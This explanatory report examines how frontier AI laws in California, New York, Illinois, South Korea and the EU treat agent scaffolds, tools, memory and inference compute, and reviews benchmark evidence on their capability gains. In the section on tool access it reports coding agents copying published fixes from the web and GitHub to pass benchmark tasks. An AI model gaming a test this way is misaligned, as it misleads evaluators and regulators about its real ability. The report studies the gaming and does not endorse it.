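# Agentic Scaffolding, Tool Access and Autonomy in Frontier AI Statutes

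## What do frontier AI laws attach to, and what can be added to a model after training?

Frontier AI laws place safety and disclosure duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a dedicated statute, while South Korea and the European Union have included comparable duties in broader AI acts. Coverage usually depends on how much computing the developer used to train the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes this approach as governance of training, with the trained model as the unit of regulation.

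Companies increasingly sell AI agents, which combine a trained model with software that feeds it information, carries out the actions specified in its output and calls it repeatedly until a task ends. The model's developer, or a firm that had no part in training it, can add or improve this software long after training ends. Whether a frontier law covers the resulting capability depends partly on how agents work and partly on how the law is written.

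### Weights and training compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights. The developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, compares its predictions with the words that come next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Once training stops, the weights change only if someone trains the model further.

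Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard language model, engineers commonly estimate it as

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 400 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

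FLOP here means a total number of operations, not operations per second, though commentators on these laws disagree about this. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the Korean threshold as a number of operations per second, while the law firm Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) describes it as a cumulative total. Cooley's reading makes better sense, because a computer's speed is a poor measure of how much training a model has had.

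Running the finished model also takes computing power, called inference compute. The matching rule of thumb is two operations per weight for each token, so a job of one million tokens on the model above would use roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOP, about one sixty-millionth of what its training took. Users can run as many such jobs as they can pay for.

### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a programmer at an accounting firm asks an agent to find and fix the fault that makes invoices dated 3 April appear in the system as 4 March.

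The work starts in the software around the model, called the scaffold or, often among benchmark operators, the harness. The scaffold sends the model a text containing the programmer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model can only return text, so it cannot open a file itself. Here it returns a request, in a format the scaffold recognises, to search the firm's code for the function that reads dates. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

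The model next outputs a request to open a particular file, then a proposed edit, then a request to run the firm's automatic tests. Two tests fail. The error messages go into the next call, the model produces a corrected edit, and the tests pass. The model then returns a closing message with no tool request, and the loop ends.

A programmer could have done much of this with the bare model by pasting the right file into a chat window, copying out the suggested repair, running the tests and typing in the errors. Tool access and the scaffold automate these steps and let the model's output respond to what happened on the machine.

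The scaffold also supplies the model's memory as text, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. On a long job, the scaffold may save notes to a file, such as a reminder that this firm writes the day before the month in dates, and insert them again the following week. The scaffold might also use extra inference compute by allowing much longer reasoning before each edit, or by running ten attempts in parallel and keeping one that passes the tests. Autonomy is largely a matter of permission. The same scaffold can stop for the programmer's approval before every command or run for hours without stopping.

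At the end of the job every weight has the same value as at the beginning.

### Two meanings of "post-training"

Engineers use the word "post-training" for work that changes a model's weights after pre-training, the first stage of training on a broad mass of text. Before release, a developer normally continues with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. Policy writing sometimes uses the same word for whatever people do to a model once all training is over. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses it both ways. It describes post-training as an increasingly expensive phase of model development, and elsewhere gives scaffolds as an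 example of "post-training enhancements".

When reading a statute, it is more useful to distinguish changes that alter a model's weights from changes that don't. Fine-tuning uses training compute and produces new weights, both of which legislators can refer to, while adding a scaffold involves neither. The difficult questions about frontier laws mostly concern scaffolds, tools, memory and inference compute that make a model more capable without retraining it.

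Goemans and colleagues define the boundary slightly differently. They call an improvement a "non-model gain" if it does not come from pre-training or standard post-training, and they distinguish three sources of such gains.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs, for instance on longer reasoning or many parallel attempts. It depends partly on training. According to the paper, the technique did little for earlier models and became effective once reinforcement learning had made models better suited to it.

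Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, prompting strategies and scaffolds that coordinate several copies. One example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It is credited as the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The category also includes fine-tuning for a narrow use, which changes the weights, so systems gain is not limited to additions made without retraining. A law that counts fine-tuning could therefore cover part of the category and miss the rest.

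Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers could not obtain, such as classified data or government expertise in weapons. It is the least relevant to the state statutes because governments hold many of these assets, and all three state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

In practice, these gains come in combination. For example, an agent that hunts for software flaws relies on tools to detect them and on plenty of inference compute to try many exploits. In the future, continual learning could also blur the boundary between memory and training, because a model's weights would keep changing while people used it. Goemans and colleagues report that today's large language models remain largely static because learning new tasks this way tends to worsen performance on old ones.

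The paper argues for governing more than models, and nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in how far responsibility shifts to the firms that build on its models. But the paper concedes that most systems built on frontier models do not advance the capability frontier in any meaningful way, and that standard tools and prompts do not change the safety risks. A statute that treated every scaffold as a new frontier system would mostly catch customer-service bots and language-learning apps. The concern for legislators is a small number of unusually effective scaffolds, which cost little compared with pre-training and which anyone can copy once the method is published.

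### The three parts of a frontier statute

Each law is easier to understand in three parts. The trigger is the condition that brings a model or company under the law. The duties are what a covered company must do. The definitions of harm and reportable incident determine which dangers the company must assess and which events it must report.

The three American state laws share a template. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies when a model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties include publishing a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and reporting on new or substantially modified models when the company deploys them. The harms the law covers include a cyberattack that a model carries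 out without meaningful human oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same definitions, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit.

A scaffold may matter a great deal under one part of such a law and not at all under another. Building an agent around a model adds nothing to the model's training compute, so it cannot push the model over the law's compute threshold. If the model is already over the threshold, the agent might still count as a substantial modification that requires a new report, or it might do something that fits the definition of a reportable incident. Neither the compute threshold nor the passage on unsupervised cyberattacks is therefore enough on its own to show whether the law covers agents.

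In the state laws, the mandatory duties and the harm definitions cover only frontier models, so a model below the trigger falls outside both, however capable an agent somebody builds on it. Any other provisions on autonomy in these statutes also apply only to models that meet the trigger.

### The laws as they stood in December 2026

- California, SB 53: in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).
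- New York, RAISE Act: amended on 27 March 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).
- Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: signed on 6 July 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), with the framework and audit duties following on 1 January 2028.
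- South Korea, AI Basic Act: in effect since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.
- European Union, AI Act: threshold in force, with a presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, according to Ansari.

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP that Cooley reports for South Korea comes from the science ministry's notice of a draft enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the details of the act. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported in December 2025 that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted, with a temporary suspension of fines. But according to *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, the decree that the president signed on 21 January 2026 leaves out drafted provisions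 on safety and other subjects, which is hard to reconcile with Yoo's report. It is safest to treat 10^26 as the draft's figure until it can be checked against the decree's final text.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) noted that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026. The main House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). This trigger, like those in the state laws, is based on training compute. The bill's sponsors were still rewriting the clause that decides which state laws would survive.

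### Three cases

A law triggered by training naturally addresses the company that trained the model, but a running agent may involve several parties. Ansari distinguishes the developer, the firm that deploys or integrates the model, the end user, and whoever fine-tunes the model or builds the scaffold. Three hypothetical cases divide these roles differently.

In Case A, a developer that the state laws already cover has released a frontier model and published the reports due at its release. Some months later, it launches an agent on the same model, with a code terminal, a web browser, memory of earlier sessions and permission to work for hours without approval. One company fills nearly every role. The developer has not changed the weights, so everything new about the product is systems gain.

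In Case B, an outside firm pays for access to the same model through the developer's programming interface and uses it to build an agent stronger than the developer's own. The firm never holds the weights and does no training. The developer receives the firm's requests and returns the model's outputs, but the scaffold runs on the firm's machines.

In Case C, someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. Training it took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the state threshold and five times the European one. The user runs it on rented hardware in an elaborate scaffold that uses heavy inference compute to make many attempts at each step and check them automatically. The original developer takes no part in the operation and has no practical way to stop it.

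## How much do scaffolds, tools, memory and extra computing add to measured capability?

The model in Case C was trained with half the compute at which the American state laws begin to apply. How much that shortfall matters depends on how far a scaffold, tools, memory and inference compute can raise the model's performance. Researchers have measured this in two main ways. They estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement, or they run the same model with and without the addition and compare the scores.

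### Improvement expressed as training compute

A ten-point rise on a mathematics test and a ten-point rise on a general-knowledge quiz are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the training compute of a model that has the addition, and C′ is the training compute a model of the same family would need to reach the same score without it. Both are the minimum compute needed, assuming efficient training. If a model with a web browser answers as many questions correctly as a browserless model trained with five times as much compute, the browser's gain is 5.

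Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, without running experiments of their own, for cases in which a smaller model with an addition beat a larger one without it. In one case, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on factual, mathematical and date-related questions. GPT-3 had taken an estimated 20 times as much compute to train, and a model without tools would have needed still more to match Toolformer, so Toolformer's gain was above 20.

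Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20. However, many of them, including those with the largest gains, changed the model's weights. InstructGPT, which was fine-tuned on human instructions and preferences, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text and then taking a majority vote among many answers gave a gain above 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. Goemans and colleagues cite the same survey for the claim that specialised data sets were worth a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute, but that claim also seems to rest on fine-tuning.

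The estimates for additions without retraining are smaller:

- Putting a few solved examples in the prompt had a gain above 26 on a language-understanding benchmark, and less on others. It multiplied inference compute by between 5 and 50.
- Asking the model to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, for about 10 times the inference compute.
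- LATS, a scaffold that searches through alternative solutions and learns from failed ones, had a gain above 10 on a programming benchmark, for about 80 times the inference compute.

For two other scaffolds, Davidson and colleagues found too little data to calculate a gain. They also had little confidence in any individual figure, because the published experiments often differed in other ways besides the addition being measured. The gain depends on the benchmark, model family and model size. For instance, chain-of-thought prompting typically helps larger models more.

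The 2023 figures also don't transfer directly to a model released in 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, describes how chain-of-thought began as an external technique used with GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1 model. A model that already reasons at length before answering gains little from being asked to do so.

The measure is still useful for seeing how a scaffold could matter to a compute threshold. Suppose the scaffold in Case C brings a gain of 5 on a coding benchmark. The model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so

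C′ = 5 × (5 × 10^25) = 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

On that benchmark, the agent performs like an unaided model trained with two and a half times the state threshold of 10^26, although its own training compute is half the threshold. Any gain above a factor of 2 would have made it perform like an unaided model over the threshold while it legally remained under it.

The equivalence between a scaffold and extra training compute holds only for the benchmark used to measure it. More training compute tends to improve a model across many subjects, while a scaffold built for coding may not improve its knowledge of chemistry. A scaffold that matches a fivefold increase in training compute on one test is therefore weaker evidence of danger than an actual fivefold increase would be.

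The extra computing needed to run the model is also small compared with the computing used to train it. With LATS's multiplier of 80, the million-token job in the earlier illustration would take 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/750,000 of the FLOP used in training.

Later work has done little to update the estimates for scaffolds. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a preliminary attempt to project them forward, concluded that existing data were insufficient and that experiments were needed. It listed problems with the compute-equivalent gain itself among the weaknesses of its analysis. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* measured compute-equivalent gains experimentally on a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million weights, but it tested improvements to the training algorithm, not scaffolds. A similar experiment on scaffolds would need a family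 of models with known training compute, each tested with and without the scaffold. The 2026 comparisons described below report scores, which nobody can convert into FLOP without results from such an experiment.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

The largest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. Scores reflect efficiency as well as success. For each level that an agent completes, the basic formula is

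level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²,

with a cap slightly above the human standard. An agent that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and a level the agent never finishes scores zero.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both come from the benchmark's semi-private set of games, which the foundation withholds from the public. The difference was how the software handled the record of play.

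The Standard harness shows the model a history of the game and the model's own visible replies, in which it can leave notes for later. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after each action and drops the oldest turns once the history grows too long. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

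The headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize published the full set, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
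| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The Provider Adapter added between 36 and 81 points at equal effort. It also cost less at every setting, so the improvement did not come from more inference compute. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. A model that can reuse its earlier conclusions has less to work out again at each move.

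The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many press reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so changing the model added 54.9 percentage points and then changing the harness added 37.2. The article's title therefore gives the harness too much credit.

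OpenAI had tested the same kind of change on Sol. Its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about one-sixth of the output tokens, after the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. OpenAI was testing its own product. It sells the interface that provides both settings and recommends it at the end of the post. ARC Prize's later results for Astra were in the same direction.

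Neither test separates retained reasoning from compaction. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to do so with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games. His mean scores were:

- 9.2 with the Standard harness;
- 63.1 when the model summarised old turns instead of losing them;
- 36.3 with the same summaries but without the prompt's invitation to take notes;
- 71.8 with the Provider Adapter, which has summaries and retained reasoning but no such invitation.

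Summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap without any retained reasoning. A developer without privileged access to the model's hidden state, such as the outside firm in Case B, could therefore build most of this improvement with ordinary text.

The individual shares are much less certain. Lencevicius counted one run for each harness and game, and two runs of the same game under the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. Replacing a single run shifts the share of the gap attributed to retained reasoning between 57% and 35%. He had also selected games on which the Provider Adapter was already well ahead.

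### Memory

The cleanest controlled evidence is for memory. Lencevicius also built an artificial test, and registered his predictions and method before running it. In each episode, the agent learned a fact early on and needed it much later to choose among ten options. One version of the scaffold kept the full history. The other kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens, so the fact had dropped out by the time the agent needed it. In half of the episodes, the agent could look the fact up again.

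With the full history, gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, succeeded in all 200 episodes where it could look the fact up and all 200 where it could not. With the shorter history, it still succeeded in all 200 when it could look the fact up, but in only 15 (7.5%) when it could not, which is close to chance. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, succeeded in all 200 when it could look the fact up and in none when it could not. Telling gpt-6-luna to carry useful information forward in notes raised its success rate on facts it could not look up to 28.5%.

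Lencevicius acknowledges that the collapse in the last condition is partly a result of the design, because an agent cannot use information that no longer exists. But the experiment also shows that a poor memory mostly makes the agent slower and more expensive to run when the information is still available, whereas memory determines the outcome when the agent has worked out something it cannot observe again.

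That distinction probably explains much of the difference between game and coding benchmarks. A coding agent that forgets what a file contains can reopen it, but an agent that forgets the rules of an unfamiliar game may have to rediscover them through more actions, each of which lowers its score.

Memory can still matter a good deal in coding when the context window is very small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a window of only 20,480 tokens and compared two configurations of one scaffold on 169 tasks. The control supplied the full conversation in order. The alternative shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent stalled or repeated itself. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 with the control to 72 with the alternative, which also helped three other models without further adjustment. The two changes were tested together,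 so the result does not isolate the effect of memory, and 20,480 tokens is a small window by 2026 standards. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared five ways of managing the history and found, in Lencevicius's summary, that the choice mattered more as the window shrank.

Saving records from one task to the next has shown weaker results. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), agents worked through a long stream of visual puzzles, saving programs and notes for later use. When tested on 100 new puzzles made from the same basic operations, none of the scaffolds with stored material generalised measurably. In one variant, a stronger model, GLM, solved 98% of the puzzles in the stream and wrote every program and note, but the smaller Qwen model could not use them on the new puzzles.

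Before any further training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with the more elaborate scaffold, which stored memory, and 31 in a simple loop that kept no records. Training that changed Qwen's weights, by teaching it to imitate expert corrections, raised the number to between 47 and 52, because Qwen learned both to operate the scaffold and to solve the puzzles better.

### Coding agents

Goemans and colleagues write that a model's performance "hinges strongly" on finding the best scaffold, citing the firm Poetiq among others. Older coding results give this some support. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for an agent to repair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and 63.7% with its developer's own scaffold. The figures were 64.9% and 72.7% for the later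 Claude Sonnet 4, and 74.2% and 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The gap falls from about 11 points to 8 and then 2 as the models get stronger. According to the survey, these comparisons are not perfectly controlled. They also cover only three models from two companies. But more careful tests on recent models also find small differences.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), the most useful of these studies, ran seven models in three scaffolds and then repeated runs with nothing changed. The repeats matter because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In earlier work that the paper cites, scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, so a gap of that size between single runs in two scaffolds can easily arise by chance.

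Two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full commercial or open-source products with file-editing tools, long instructions and automatic compaction. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2) across the four models that attempted the larger set of tasks. Eight of the twelve differences between pairs of scaffolds on individual models were within 5 points. On the hardest 45 tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

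The choice of scaffold sometimes had larger effects, in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not resume responses that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Someone who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

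*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 642 longer coding tasks. Three open-weight models were each run in three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. Most of the rest came from the task and from differences between attempts. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could have improved their scores only slightly.

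METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, compared its default scaffolds with commercial coding agents in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It used bootstrap samples, which repeat the calculation many times on random redraws of the results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic and OpenAI had each trained the model their agent used, but their knowledge of it brought no clear advantage on these tasks.

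Scaffolds had a much clearer effect on token use than on success rates. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and all but the largest gap were compatible with no difference. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

These studies mostly compare one working scaffold with another. Even mini-SWE-agent lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. The studies therefore offer little evidence about what happens when a model moves from a chat window, where it can't run anything, to its first competent scaffold. Liu and Han cite a case that suggests how large that step may be. One scaffold scored 19.1% on a benchmark through a minimal connection and 73.4% through a complete one. For Case A, much of the gain may come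 from the first terminal and the first loop, with later refinements adding less.

### Tool access and copied answers

Tests of tool access are weakened when an agent can use a tool to find the answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects whose repairs are available online. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair. They discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the network.

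Dan and colleagues had the same problem. During an earlier audit, one frontier model copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Counting the other 114 would have overstated its programming ability.

Finding a solution online is a capability, and a user who wants a fault repaired may not mind where the repair came from. But a regulator can learn little from this about how the agent would handle a problem that nobody has solved. ARC Prize makes a similar distinction for Astra, which it also tested in PRO-LONG, a scaffold with a secure space for running code. There the model wrote its own maze solvers, planners and other programs for the games. Because the people in the human trials had no such tools, ARC Prize attributes that performance to the model and tools combined.

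More tools do not always help. According to Liu and Han's summary, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* found that capable models performed as well with only a command line as with a larger set of tools, and at lower cost.

### Inference compute and several agents

Extra inference compute tends to bring diminishing returns, whether it goes into longer reasoning or more attempts. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive a relationship that earlier experiments had observed, in which accuracy rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute:

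accuracy ≈ a + b × log(inference compute).

Under this relationship, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. If using 10 times the starting compute adds 8 points, adding another 8 requires 100 times the starting compute. The relationship cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the gain from each tenfold increase depends on the model and the task.

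In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, although the run with no reasoning scored higher than the low-effort run. The maximum-effort run was also the cheapest of the six, evidently because more reasoning per move avoided enough wasted moves to reduce the total cost. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference because every score was already close to 100%.

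For Case C, the important question is whether inference compute can make up for a smaller model. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion weights, which performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers applied a new inference-scaling method. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 were trained differently, so the extra tokens may not account for all of the difference.

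Longer attempts can also indicate that a model is failing. In tests by Dan and colleagues, the median failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one, with the same model and scaffold. Harder tasks would produce this pattern even if persistence helped, but the pattern still makes token count alone a poor guide to capability.

When many agents attempt the same task, there must be a way to choose among their answers. If an automatic test can recognise a correct answer, one success in a hundred attempts is enough. Without such a test, the agents could vote, but voting improves on a single agent only if they tend to fail on different tasks. For example, if three agents each solve two out of three tasks, the majority is right on all three when each agent fails on a different task, but does no better than a single agent when they all fail on the same one.

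*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) measured this overlap with 30 workers on 55 coding tasks. Each worker was a run of Claude Sonnet or Claude Haiku 4.5, and the workers differed in model, instructions and random variation. A majority failed on 23 tasks, including some on which all 30 failed, so a majority vote had an error rate of 41.8%. The average for a single worker was 35.6%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study detected no benefit or harm from voting.

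The workers came from one model family and had similar prompts, which made voting more likely to fail. Models from different companies might make more varied mistakes. The agents also did not divide a task between them, as a planner, programmer and reviewer would. There appears to be no published controlled comparison of such a team with one agent using the same model and the same total inference compute. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a related experiment, in which researchers would hold the model fixed and add parts of the scaffold one at a time, but they did not run it.

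### Unfamiliar tasks

A scaffold can score well because its builders have already solved part of the problem. While developing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness called Duke on a variant of one game, but 0% with or without the harness on another game.

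ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses are a poor measure of general intelligence. The first result still matters for frontier laws, because a person who wants an agent for one dangerous purpose does not need it to be good at everything and can put a lot of work into a scaffold for that purpose. The second result limits what anyone can infer about other purposes from a high score on one.

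Models can now write their own scaffolds, with uneven success. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), frontier models built a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, played five games with it and rewrote its code twice. Performance across 27 such sequences ranged from zero to nearly the maximum. Later revisions did not reliably carry over to other games, and some damaged abilities an earlier version had.

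*Schema* (2026) gives an example of how that damage happens. In its harness, the model writes a program that predicts how a game will behave. In one game, played by Claude Opus 4.8, a revision improved predictions for the current level but reduced agreement with earlier moves from 97.7% to 65.2%. With a check on such revisions, the final program reproduced 99.6% of the history. The designers conclude that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments if they have the right harness, but they were testing their own harness.

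A simpler agent can also score higher. One prize-winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition had its best run with all of its extra components switched off (ARC Prize, 2026). The entrant had found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the official score. A developer testing its agents before release has the same problem, because its test tasks may differ from the tasks users bring.

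### The main measurements

The last column of the table records whether someone other than the maker of the addition ran the test.

| Addition | Model | Baseline | Result | Independent test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Several, up to 2023 | Ordinary prompt | Compute-equivalent gain above 9 on many benchmarks | No new test; Davidson and colleagues used published results |
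| Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Standard harness, high effort | 54.8% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, ARC Prize |
| More reasoning per move | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Low effort, both in the Standard harness | 17.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, ARC Prize |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | 13.3% to 38.3% on public ARC-AGI-3 games | No, OpenAI |
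| Summaries of old turns | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Standard harness, which drops old turns | 9.2 to 63.1 on four selected games | Yes, Lencevicius; one counted run per game |
| Full history | gpt-6-luna | Most recent 24,000 tokens | 15 to 200 successes out of 200 when the fact was unrecoverable | Lencevicius's own artificial test, registered in advance |
| Shortened tool results and help when stalled | One fixed model, then three others | Full conversation in a 20,480-token window | 43 to 72 of 169 coding tasks for the first model | No, Lewis |
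| Claude Code | Four models | mini-SWE-agent | Average difference of 0.2 points | Yes, Liu and Han |
| Choice among three coding scaffolds | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Inkling | Worst scaffold for each model | Differences of 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points | Yes, Dan and colleagues |
| Claude Code; Codex | Claude Opus 4.5; GPT-5 | METR's default scaffolds | Ahead in 50.7% and 14.5% of bootstrap samples | Yes, though METR supplied the baseline |
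| Majority vote of 30 workers | Claude Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 | Average single worker | Error of 41.8% against 35.6%, not a significant difference | No, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues |
| Duke harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | No harness | 0% to 97.1% on one game; 0% both ways on another | Partly; ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses and then tested them |

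## Do such additions create capability or reveal what the model already had?

Test scores show how much an addition helps, but not where the improvement comes from. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 under a different harness, with the same weights. Perhaps the model could already play the games and the Standard harness hindered it. Or perhaps the model and the new harness together could do something the model could not do alone.

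The difference matters because frontier laws require developers to assess models. If a scaffold only reveals latent capability, which the model's weights already support, then a duty to assess the model covers whatever an agent built on it can do. An unexpectedly dangerous agent would suggest poor testing. If a scaffold creates capability, a developer could test the model thoroughly and still miss what the agent can do, and a duty to assess the model might not cover the agent. After an accident in Case B, the developer would have good reason to attribute the dangerous ability to the outside firm's scaffold, and the firm to attribute it to the model.

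### The argument that scaffolds reveal capability

Some evidence suggests that scaffolds help strong models more than weaker ones. If a scaffold supplied an ability from outside, it should help both about equally. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment in which models designed their own improvement process as they ran. A strong model did better this way than with two ready-made procedures, while a medium one did worse.

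Other results are more mixed. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. On the easier tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was smaller for stronger Claude models, at 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder tasks, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. These figures exclude runs affected by a software fault, and the gaps may differ in normal use because Starace kept reasoning switched off and one scaffold had different tools from the other two. Haiku's wide gap on the easier tasks came mainly from a scaffold that made it much worse. On the harder tasks, a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles beat a simple loop by 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, so the weakest of the three models gained a good deal, though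 less than the strongest.

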